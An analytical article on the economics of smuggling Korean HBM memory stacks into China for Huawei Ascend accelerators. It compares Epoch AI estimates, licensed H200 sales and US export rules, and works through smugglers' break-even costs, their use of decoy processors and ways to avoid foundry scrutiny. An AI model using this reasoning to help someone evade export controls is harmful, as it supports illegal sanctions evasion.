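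The economics are harder to assess for accelerators with more memory. 서 and 한 both calculate that the usual six to eight stacks would cost $24,000 to $32,000, excluding the processor, server and electricity. The 960DT appears to need eight. Nvidia's B300 also has eight 36 GB stacks, and Epoch AI estimates that the whole accelerator costs about $40,000. At MegaGrid's contract prices, the memory in a B300 costs only $3,000 to $4,100. A Huawei customer who bought eight stacks in Shenzhen would spend almost as much on memory alone as a buyer elsewhere pays for a complete and much faster Nvidia chip.

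Nobody has published a price for the 960DT. If its other parts cost $10,000, the finished chip would have to be worth at least $42,000 to justify buying memory at $4,000 a stack, or $52,500 with an 80% packaging yield. Huawei says the 960DT has twice the performance of the 950DT. If customers would also pay twice the 950DT's September price, or about $74,000, that would comfortably cover the memory.

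### Why buyers might accept the price

Higher accelerator prices are the best-supported explanation. Between July and September, the quoted price of a 950DT rose by roughly $6,000 to $12,000, or $1,500 to $3,000 for each of its four stacks. Reuters' sources blamed the cost of HBM, but a seller can pass that cost on only if customers have no better alternative. The 950PR also became more expensive, even though it probably has no HBM. Strong demand for Chinese accelerators lets their makers pay more for memory, and expensive memory limits how many accelerators they can offer, which raises accelerator prices further.

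Huawei also has competitors for the memory. Reuters' sources said Cambricon had raised the indicated price of its next chip, the 690, by 20% to 30% in two months, and MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had made similar increases. Cambricon responded that it had not issued any news of a price rise, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*. The same article cites a brokerage that describes the 690 as having 196 GB of HBM3. Since HBM3E can generally replace HBM3, Cambricon may want the same stacks as Huawei's customers.

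A buyer might also use smuggled memory only for the last few accelerators in an order. If a company needs 64 chips for one cabinet and has Chinese memory for 60, the remaining four would need 16 stacks, costing $64,000. That adds only $1,000 per chip when averaged over the whole cabinet, but each of the last four chips still has to be worth the $16,000 of memory inside it. The company should pay more than that only if an incomplete cabinet would be much less useful or if it would miss a deadline.

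Perhaps hardly anyone pays $4,000. Brokers may quote that price to customers who want a few stacks quickly, while larger buyers negotiate a lower one. The broker did say that stacks sell at this price, but not how many. The market is so small and secretive that two buyers could easily pay very different amounts on the same day.

Huawei has reportedly asked some customers to bring their own memory. How much these customers can pay smugglers for it depends on what Huawei charges for the rest of the accelerator. If a finished 950DT is worth $37,000 and Huawei charges $20,000 for one without memory, the customer can pay up to $17,000 for the memory, or $4,250 a stack. If Huawei charges $30,000, the customer can pay only $1,750 a stack. None of the press accounts mention what Huawei charges.

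The September quote is high, but a stack doesn't cost $6,000 or more, presumably because buyers want a discount for memory that may fail early and comes with no warranty. Smugglers also compete with one another, which can lower the price. The price can be anywhere between the smuggler's costs and the most a buyer would pay.

### What the smuggler needs to break even

A smuggler pays for every stack that leaves the packaging firm but earns money only from those that still work after removal. The calculation is simple:

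share that must survive = total cost per stack sent ÷ price received per working stack

Suppose each stack costs $1,000 to buy, package, transport and remove. If a working stack sells for $4,000, the smuggler breaks even when one in four survives. If half survive, a smuggler who sends 1,000 stacks spends $1 million and takes in $2 million. The $1,000 is illustrative, and the smuggler may receive less than $4,000 because the broker and the workshop also need to earn something. The table varies both figures.

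| Cost per stack sent | Smuggler receives $2,000 | Smuggler receives $3,000 | Smuggler receives $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 25% | 17% | 13% |
| $1,000 | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| $1,500 | 75% | 50% | 38% |
| $2,600 | Always a loss | 87% | 65% |

A smuggler with costs of $1,000 would have lost money at the price of a year ago, even if every stack had survived. This fits The Information's report that the method has only begun to catch on. It also suggests that the HBM3E sold in China in late 2025 arrived more cheaply, perhaps as loose stacks that nobody had to remove from a package.

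The largest cost is probably the memory. A design firm that could buy HBM3E for around $500 a stack could spend another $500 on everything else and keep the total to $1,000. With the same other costs, a smuggler paying the spot price of $2,100 would spend $2,600 a stack, and about two thirds of the stacks would have to survive to break even at $4,000. The lower price gives smugglers a strong reason to own a design firm.

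It is still unclear why a memory maker would sell cheaply to a tiny firm when Nvidia can't get enough. The smuggler may have placed his orders before the shortage became severe, or he may pay well above the contract price. The quantity and price of his orders are not public.

Even if a smuggler buys memory cheaply, he gives up the profit he could make by selling it intact. If he paid $500 for a stack and resold it outside China for $2,100, he would make $1,600. Sending it to Shenzhen at a total cost of $1,000 earns as much only if at least 65% of the stacks survive heating. For a 24 GB stack with a spot price of $1,400, the required survival rate is about 48%. Smuggling at lower survival rates makes sense only if he can't resell the memory openly, for example because his supplier forbids it or would notice. Otherwise, workshops must be recovering more of the stacks than press accounts suggest,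 or small sellers can't get the spot price.

The smuggler should care much less about the price of the decoy processor than about how easily the memory comes off it. A $40 processor carrying four stacks adds $10 to the cost of each, which raises the share that must survive removal for him to break even from 25% to 25.25%. A $400 processor would raise it to 27.5%. But if ten more stacks in every hundred survived, he would earn another $400 for each stack sent.

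Designing the processor could cost more than making it, since a new chip requires engineers and a set of masks for printing its circuits. If these cost $5 million, they would add $500 per stack over 10,000 stacks but only $50 over 100,000. A small operation would do better to reuse an old design, which is good enough for a processor that nobody intends to run.

Seizures would add little to the cost unless they were common. If customs officers caught one package in ten, the required survival rate in the $1,000 example would rise from 25% to about 28%. A prison sentence matters more to a smuggler than the lost stock, so he may want a large profit to justify the risk.

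### What could bring the price down

CXMT could lower the price fastest, because its memory would reach the same buyers without smuggling. A customer who could buy a working Chinese stack for $1,500 would have little reason to pay $4,000 for a used Korean one, unless the extra speed was worth the difference. But CXMT's output is still small, and the company may charge as much as buyers will pay during the shortage.

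More memory from South Korea and the United States would reduce the part of the price that comes from the spot market. An industry source told 권 that new factories will not add much supply until late 2027 or early 2028 at the earliest, and Meritz expects investment made now to raise output only from the middle of 2028. But the average export price of South Korean HBM fell by 3.6% in August 2026 after rising steeply from March to July, and 서울신문's *HBM 수출단가, 5개월 만에 내렸다* (2026) notes that some observers took this as a sign of growing supply. The average could also have fallen because makers shipped a cheaper mix of products that month, and TrendForce published its forecast of a 121% increase after these figures came out.

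Falling demand would lower the price of smuggled stacks faster than new factories would. *반도체 수출 5000억弗 눈앞…내년 호황의 복병은 '가격'* (손, 2026) reports that many forecasters expect South Korea's chip boom to continue in 2027, but identifies prices as the main risk. If accelerator prices fell, the amount a buyer could pay for smuggled memory would fall by a larger percentage, because the buyer's other costs stay the same. For example, if the price of a 950DT with $5,000 of other parts fell by about a third, from $37,000 to $25,000, the most a buyer could pay for a stack would fall by 38%, from $8,000 to $5,000. If the 950DT sold for $20,000, that maximum would be below $4,000. Chinese companies might also pay less for Huawei's chips if they could buy more from Nvidia.

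More smugglers would increase supply too. Tighter enforcement would probably raise the price by driving some of them out, unless it also deterred buyers.

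## What smuggled memory adds to China's AI computing supply

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, about 80,000 of them with smuggled HBM. Epoch reached the total by working out how many chips each source of memory could support. The table shows the chip counts and the chips' computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak speed of one Nvidia H100.

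| Source of memory | Chip | Number made | H100-equivalents | Combined bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 379,000 | 1.20 million TB/s |
| Stockpile, plus memory smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 339,000 | 1.38 million TB/s |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 121,000 | 0.96 million TB/s |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | 0.32 million TB/s |
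| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 3.86 million TB/s |

The chip counts and the total of 880,000 H100-equivalents come from Epoch AI. The 910C's computing power is what remains of that total after subtracting the other chips, and the other figures are calculated from Huawei's specifications.

Smuggled memory goes into about 5% of the chips and supports about 5% of the computing power. Its share of the bandwidth is higher, at 8%, because the 950DT has faster memory than the other two chips. Smuggled memory matters most for the 950DT. Chinese HBM is enough for 240,000 of these chips, and smuggled stacks raise that number by a third.

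That ratio may be too low. CXMT reportedly began mass-producing HBM3E only in November, so Chinese companies probably made much less HBM in 2026 than Epoch AI expected. If their memory was enough for only 80,000 chips and the smuggling estimate was right, half of the year's 950DTs would contain smuggled memory.

Epoch AI indirectly attributes another 150,000 910Cs to memory smuggled in 2025, bringing the total to 230,000 chips, or 15% of that year's output and about 18% of its computing power.

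The total of 1.5 million agrees with what Huawei expected to ship, as reported by the Wall Street Journal. But half of that total comes from another press report, about Huawei's plans for the 950PR, so the agreement is little evidence for the HBM estimates.

### How Epoch AI estimated the smuggling

Epoch AI estimated the figure of 80,000 from the monthly revenue reports of CoAsia and Faraday, the two companies that SemiAnalysis linked to HBM smuggling in 2025. It treated any revenue above their normal level as sales of smuggled memory and divided it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte to estimate the quantity. It then assumed that Huawei received 80% of this memory, in line with its share of China's AI chip production.

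The number of chips gives a rough estimate of how much memory was smuggled. Eighty thousand 950DTs with 96 GB each contain 7.7 million gigabytes. If that is 80% of the smuggled total, smugglers brought in 9.6 million gigabytes, which would cost $144 million at $15 per gigabyte. The same calculation for the 150,000 910Cs gives $360 million. Both sums would be a quarter higher if Epoch AI also assumed that a fifth of packages fail, as it does for the stockpile.

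Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative and says readers should treat it as a scenario. The main problem is that revenue can rise for many reasons, and neither company's monthly total shows what it sold or to whom.

Rising memory prices make the method even less reliable for 2026. A memory distributor such as CoAsia could sell the same number of chips and still report far more revenue. Patel and colleagues said in September 2025 that the two companies' revenue had returned to normal, so the 2026 estimate seems to depend on a new rise in revenue, which higher prices alone could have caused.

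The method could also miss a lot of smuggling. Unless the smuggler who spoke to The Information buys through CoAsia or Faraday, his orders would not appear in either company's revenue. The estimate of 80,000 chips may therefore include little of the trade that produced the $4,000 price.

### Does the $4,000 price change the estimate?

The Shenzhen broker's price of $111 to $167 per gigabyte is about seven to eleven times what Epoch AI assumed. The same revenue corresponds to less memory at a higher price, so the result depends heavily on which price is used.

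| Price per gigabyte | What it represents | 950DTs with smuggled HBM |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | Epoch AI's assumption | 80,000 |
| $20 | Highest contract price inferred for HBM3E | 60,000 |
| $58 | Spot price in August 2026 | 21,000 |
| $111 | $4,000 for a 36 GB stack | 11,000 |
| $167 | $4,000 for a 24 GB stack | 7,000 |

The bottom two rows are probably too low, because $4,000 is the price at the end of the route and CoAsia and Faraday would have sold the memory much earlier. The right price is what they charged, which in 2025 could well have been close to $15. By late 2026, a seller who knew about the shortage would have asked for more, probably between $15 and $58.

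Breakage would lower the estimate further. Epoch AI mentions no allowance for stacks that crack or warp during removal. If only half the stacks survived, the estimate at $15 per gigabyte would fall from 80,000 chips to 40,000, and the estimate at $58 would fall to about 10,000.

### Could smugglers move that many stacks?

Each 950DT takes four stacks, so 80,000 of them would need 320,000 working stacks. If half of all stacks survived removal from the decoy processors, smugglers would have to send 640,000. At four stacks per decoy, that is 160,000 packages a year, or about 440 a day, which would fill four or five suitcases holding 100 each. On these illustrative numbers, getting the packages across the border seems unlikely to be the main obstacle.

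Getting the memory looks harder. At a contract price of around $500 each, 640,000 stacks would cost $320 million. That is a lot for a small design firm with no demand for its processors, so a trade of this size would probably need many such firms or a few large accomplices.

Although 640,000 stacks would be a large quantity for Huawei, Samsung and SK hynix might not notice the loss in their overall sales. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026 and use 52% of the world's HBM. If each chip has eight stacks, world output is about 90 million stacks, and 640,000 would be 0.7% of it.

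At $4,000 each, 320,000 working stacks would sell for $1.3 billion. The press accounts describe a much smaller business, with a few smugglers, some workshops and a method that had only begun to catch on. The high price also suggests that few stacks are available. This route therefore probably supplied well under 320,000 stacks in 2026, though other routes could have added to the total.

### Are there enough logic dies?

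Smuggled memory adds the most computing power if Huawei has logic dies but no memory to pair with them. Patel and colleagues predicted that SMIC would make more dies in 2025 than Huawei had memory for.

The predicted gap was much wider for 2026. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs if it had memory for every advanced logic die, but about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. They put SMIC's capacity for its most advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. Huawei was also building its own factories.

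A rough calculation suggests that the supply of logic dies did not limit AI chip production in 2026. Epoch AI's forecast includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, each with two dies of about 400 square millimetres. A wafer has room for about 143 such dies. Even if only one die in five worked and a fifth of the finished packages failed, Huawei would need about 7,800 wafers a month, or 13% of SMIC's expected capacity. The 910Cs would take another 9% at the same yields if none of their dies came from existing stock. SMIC also has to make phone processors and chips for Huawei's competitors, but it would have plenty of capacity left for those.

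But the capacity figures are forecasts from 2025, and there is little direct evidence of what SMIC made in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that HBM will remain the limit until 2028. It acknowledges that logic or packaging might run short first, in which case its forecasts for Chinese HBM would be upper bounds. Huawei reportedly asked customers to find memory, with no mention of logic dies, which is consistent with Epoch AI's assumption.

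The rise in the price of the 950PR is harder to explain by a shortage of HBM, because the chip probably contains none. If Huawei had many spare logic dies and plenty of the slower memory the chip uses, it could have made more 950PRs to meet demand. The worldwide DRAM shortage may have limited its supply of that memory too, or packaging may have held back production. A shortage of logic dies would also explain the price.

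The smuggled stacks are worth more to China if Huawei has spare dies. If it does, four stacks let it make a 950DT that it otherwise couldn't. If dies are scarce, Huawei would probably have used the same dies in a 950PR, so the stacks add no peak computing power, though they would still make the chip much better at decode. Huawei seems likely to have spare dies in 2026, but this is less certain than it was in 2025.

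### Nvidia chips sold under licence

Chinese companies can also get computing power from Nvidia, whose chips come with memory already attached. In January 2026 the US government began case-by-case review of applications to export the H200 to China. The H200 has the same peak computing power as the H100, but its six HBM3E stacks give it more and faster memory.

Washington approved Nvidia chip sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 H200s each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters story from August. By November, several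 large internet companies had about 10,000 each.

Much of the delay came from Beijing, which wants China to depend less on American technology. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong is the obvious place to keep them but lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

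Nvidia's accounts contain a firmer figure. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. That was about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in worldwide data-centre revenue that quarter. Kress said Nvidia was no longer shipping the products and had no current plans to resume, but she did not explain why.

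Assuming a price of $30,000 per chip for illustration, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s. That is compatible with deliveries of about 10,000 each to several companies, with some chips still on their way. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who put the number waiting in Hong Kong at about 600,000. That number is very hard to reconcile with $2.4 billion in sales, because if Nvidia had sold all of those chips for that amount, each would have cost $4,000, the reported price of one smuggled memory stack.

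Sales in earlier quarters cannot explain the difference, because Nvidia had only just shipped its first H200s to China in late August, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia may not have counted most of the chips as sold to China yet, other companies may own them, or the 600,000 figure may be wrong. Until someone explains the gap, that figure is less trustworthy than the revenue figure.

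If it is right, though, the chips in Hong Kong equal about two thirds of the computing power that Huawei will produce in 2026. They also contain 3.6 million HBM3E stacks, eleven times as many as the 80,000 950DTs need. Nobody has much reason to strip the chips for their memory, because complete cards sell for more. The six stacks from one H200 would sell for $24,000 at the Shenzhen price if they all survived. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) mentions a university that agreed in October to pay 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) for each of two complete H200 cards.

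The H200s that have reached the mainland add about as much computing power as smuggled memory might. If "several" companies means three to six, those companies have received the equivalent of 30,000 to 60,000 H100s. The 80,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate would be equivalent to 40,000. If Beijing allowed in the remaining H200s, Huawei's customers would have a much better alternative and would probably pay less for smuggled stacks.

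### Smuggled, rented and rebuilt Nvidia hardware

Smugglers also bring complete Nvidia accelerators into China. This avoids the risk of breaking the memory during removal, and the buyer doesn't need Huawei's logic dies or software. The university may have bought smuggled accelerators or licensed ones that somebody resold, since the ten buyers the United States had approved were all companies.

Smuggling complete accelerators is also more efficient than smuggling memory. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's B300 at 13.5 PFLOPS in FP4, a format with four bits per number, and the Ascend 950 at 2 PFLOPS. About 12,000 smuggled B300s would match the peak speed of 80,000 950DTs, while matching their bandwidth would take 40,000.

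Smuggling memory still has some advantages over smuggling accelerators. A stack is about a centimetre across, whereas Nvidia's newest accelerators usually come in large servers with serial numbers that investigators can trace. A Huawei chip completed with smuggled memory also looks domestic, which could be useful while Beijing is discouraging the use of Nvidia's products.

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in data centres in Singapore or Malaysia without importing anything. It is unclear how much capacity they rent this way, but the US government considered it enough of a problem to restrict it. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using remote access to get around its export controls.

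The new rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says the rule takes effect after 90 days. The law firm wrote on the day the rule was published and is probably right about the date, although some provisions could have a later deadline.

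The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks buyers there may divert them. An exception covers many American companies. The new requirements should make it harder to rent chips in those countries or smuggle them out.

One part of the rule could affect decoy processors. BIS already presumes that certain advanced logic chips are powerful enough to need a licence, and the rule gives foundries and packaging firms fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer is not on an approved list. Packaging firms would have to be more careful with processors from unknown customers. A smuggler might avoid this by using a decoy made on an older process, since a decoy doesn't need to be fast.

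Tighter limits on renting chips abroad could increase demand for smuggled memory, because companies that lose that access will want more chips at home. But the limits cannot explain the $4,000 price, because The Information reported it on 2 November, two weeks before BIS announced the rule and Nvidia confirmed that it had stopped shipping H200s.

Some companies are turning to graphics cards made for video games. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína trükkös módszerrel kerüli meg a HBM-tilalmat* (2026) reports that people in China take apart Nvidia's RTX 5090 cards and build the processors and memory into AI accelerators. The United States bans exports of the standard card to China, so Nvidia sells a modified version there. The short Hungarian article gives no quantities.

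The RTX 5090 uses GDDR7 graphics memory and has about 1.8 TB/s of bandwidth, slightly more than the 950PR. Epoch AI similarly compares the 950PR to the RTX Pro 6000, a professional card with 96 GB of GDDR7 that it considers well suited to prefill. Rebuilt gaming cards could therefore do some of the 950PR's work, and they can run small models by themselves. But they are a poor replacement for the 950DT, which has more than twice the bandwidth and at least three times the memory of a standard RTX 5090.

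### The effect on a single buyer

Smuggled stacks may matter far more to a company with an order for Huawei chips than to China's total computing supply. At $4,000 each, the 256 stacks for one cabinet of 950DTs would cost about $1 million. If Huawei has the logic dies but no other memory to put beside them, the company can't get the cabinet without these stacks.

Huawei plans to connect up to 8,192 Ascend 950s in one "SuperPoD", so the 80,000 chips in Epoch AI's scenario would fill almost ten. Epoch AI says training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips. A developer that got most of the smuggled memory could assemble a cluster that large, although 80,000 950DTs have only as much peak computing power as 40,000 H100s.

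A company training models on Huawei's Ascend chips would also have to make the cluster work. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips and failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. More memory would not have solved that software problem. Ascend chips are a safer purchase for companies that mainly want to run finished models, and those companies also gain the most from fast memory.

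Smuggled stacks may become less important once CXMT produces more. Another 80,000 accelerators would add only 10% to the number that Morgan Stanley expects Chinese HBM3E to support in 2027. However, the reported plans to use Korean memory in the 960DT could make smuggled stacks more important, especially if CXMT has trouble making the twelve-layer stacks that this chip appears to need.

### The comparison with Nvidia

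Smuggling makes almost no difference to the gap between Huawei and Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 5.9 million chips will provide 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are less than 4% of Nvidia's total, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Without the 80,000 chips that use smuggled memory, Huawei's percentage would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points.

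These figures cover Nvidia's worldwide sales, so they compare two manufacturers. China's computing supply also includes chips from Cambricon and others, Nvidia chips already in the country, and computing power its companies rent abroad. The gap in computing power between China and the United States is therefore smaller than the gap between Huawei and Nvidia.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, about 1% of Nvidia's output. It estimates that even if smugglers brought in ten times as much memory as Chinese makers supplied to Huawei, the total would rise to only about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's output.

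Even with smuggled memory, Huawei would have less total computing power than Nvidia because its chips provide much less per gigabyte of HBM. In the smuggling scenario, Huawei has eleven times its domestic supply of HBM, about as much as Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have in 2028. But by then, Nvidia's chips will provide about nine times as much computing power per gigabyte as Huawei's, up from 2.7 times in 2026. To close the rest of the gap, Huawei would need better logic dies, or more of them beside the same memory.

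Epoch AI calls this amount of smuggling implausible. The memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and about $300 billion at $111 per gigabyte, the lower of the two street prices. It would fill roughly 74 million stacks of 36 GB, about four fifths of what the whole world appears to be making in 2026. Couriers with suitcases could not carry that much, and the memory makers would certainly notice.

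The 11% figure is based on peak computing power, which favours Nvidia. Memory bandwidth is a better guide to decode performance, and on that measure Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. Eleven times as much memory would raise this to about 35%. Even in the impossible version of the smuggling scenario, Huawei would trail Nvidia by a factor of about three in decode, the work HBM is most useful for, compared with about nine in peak computing power.
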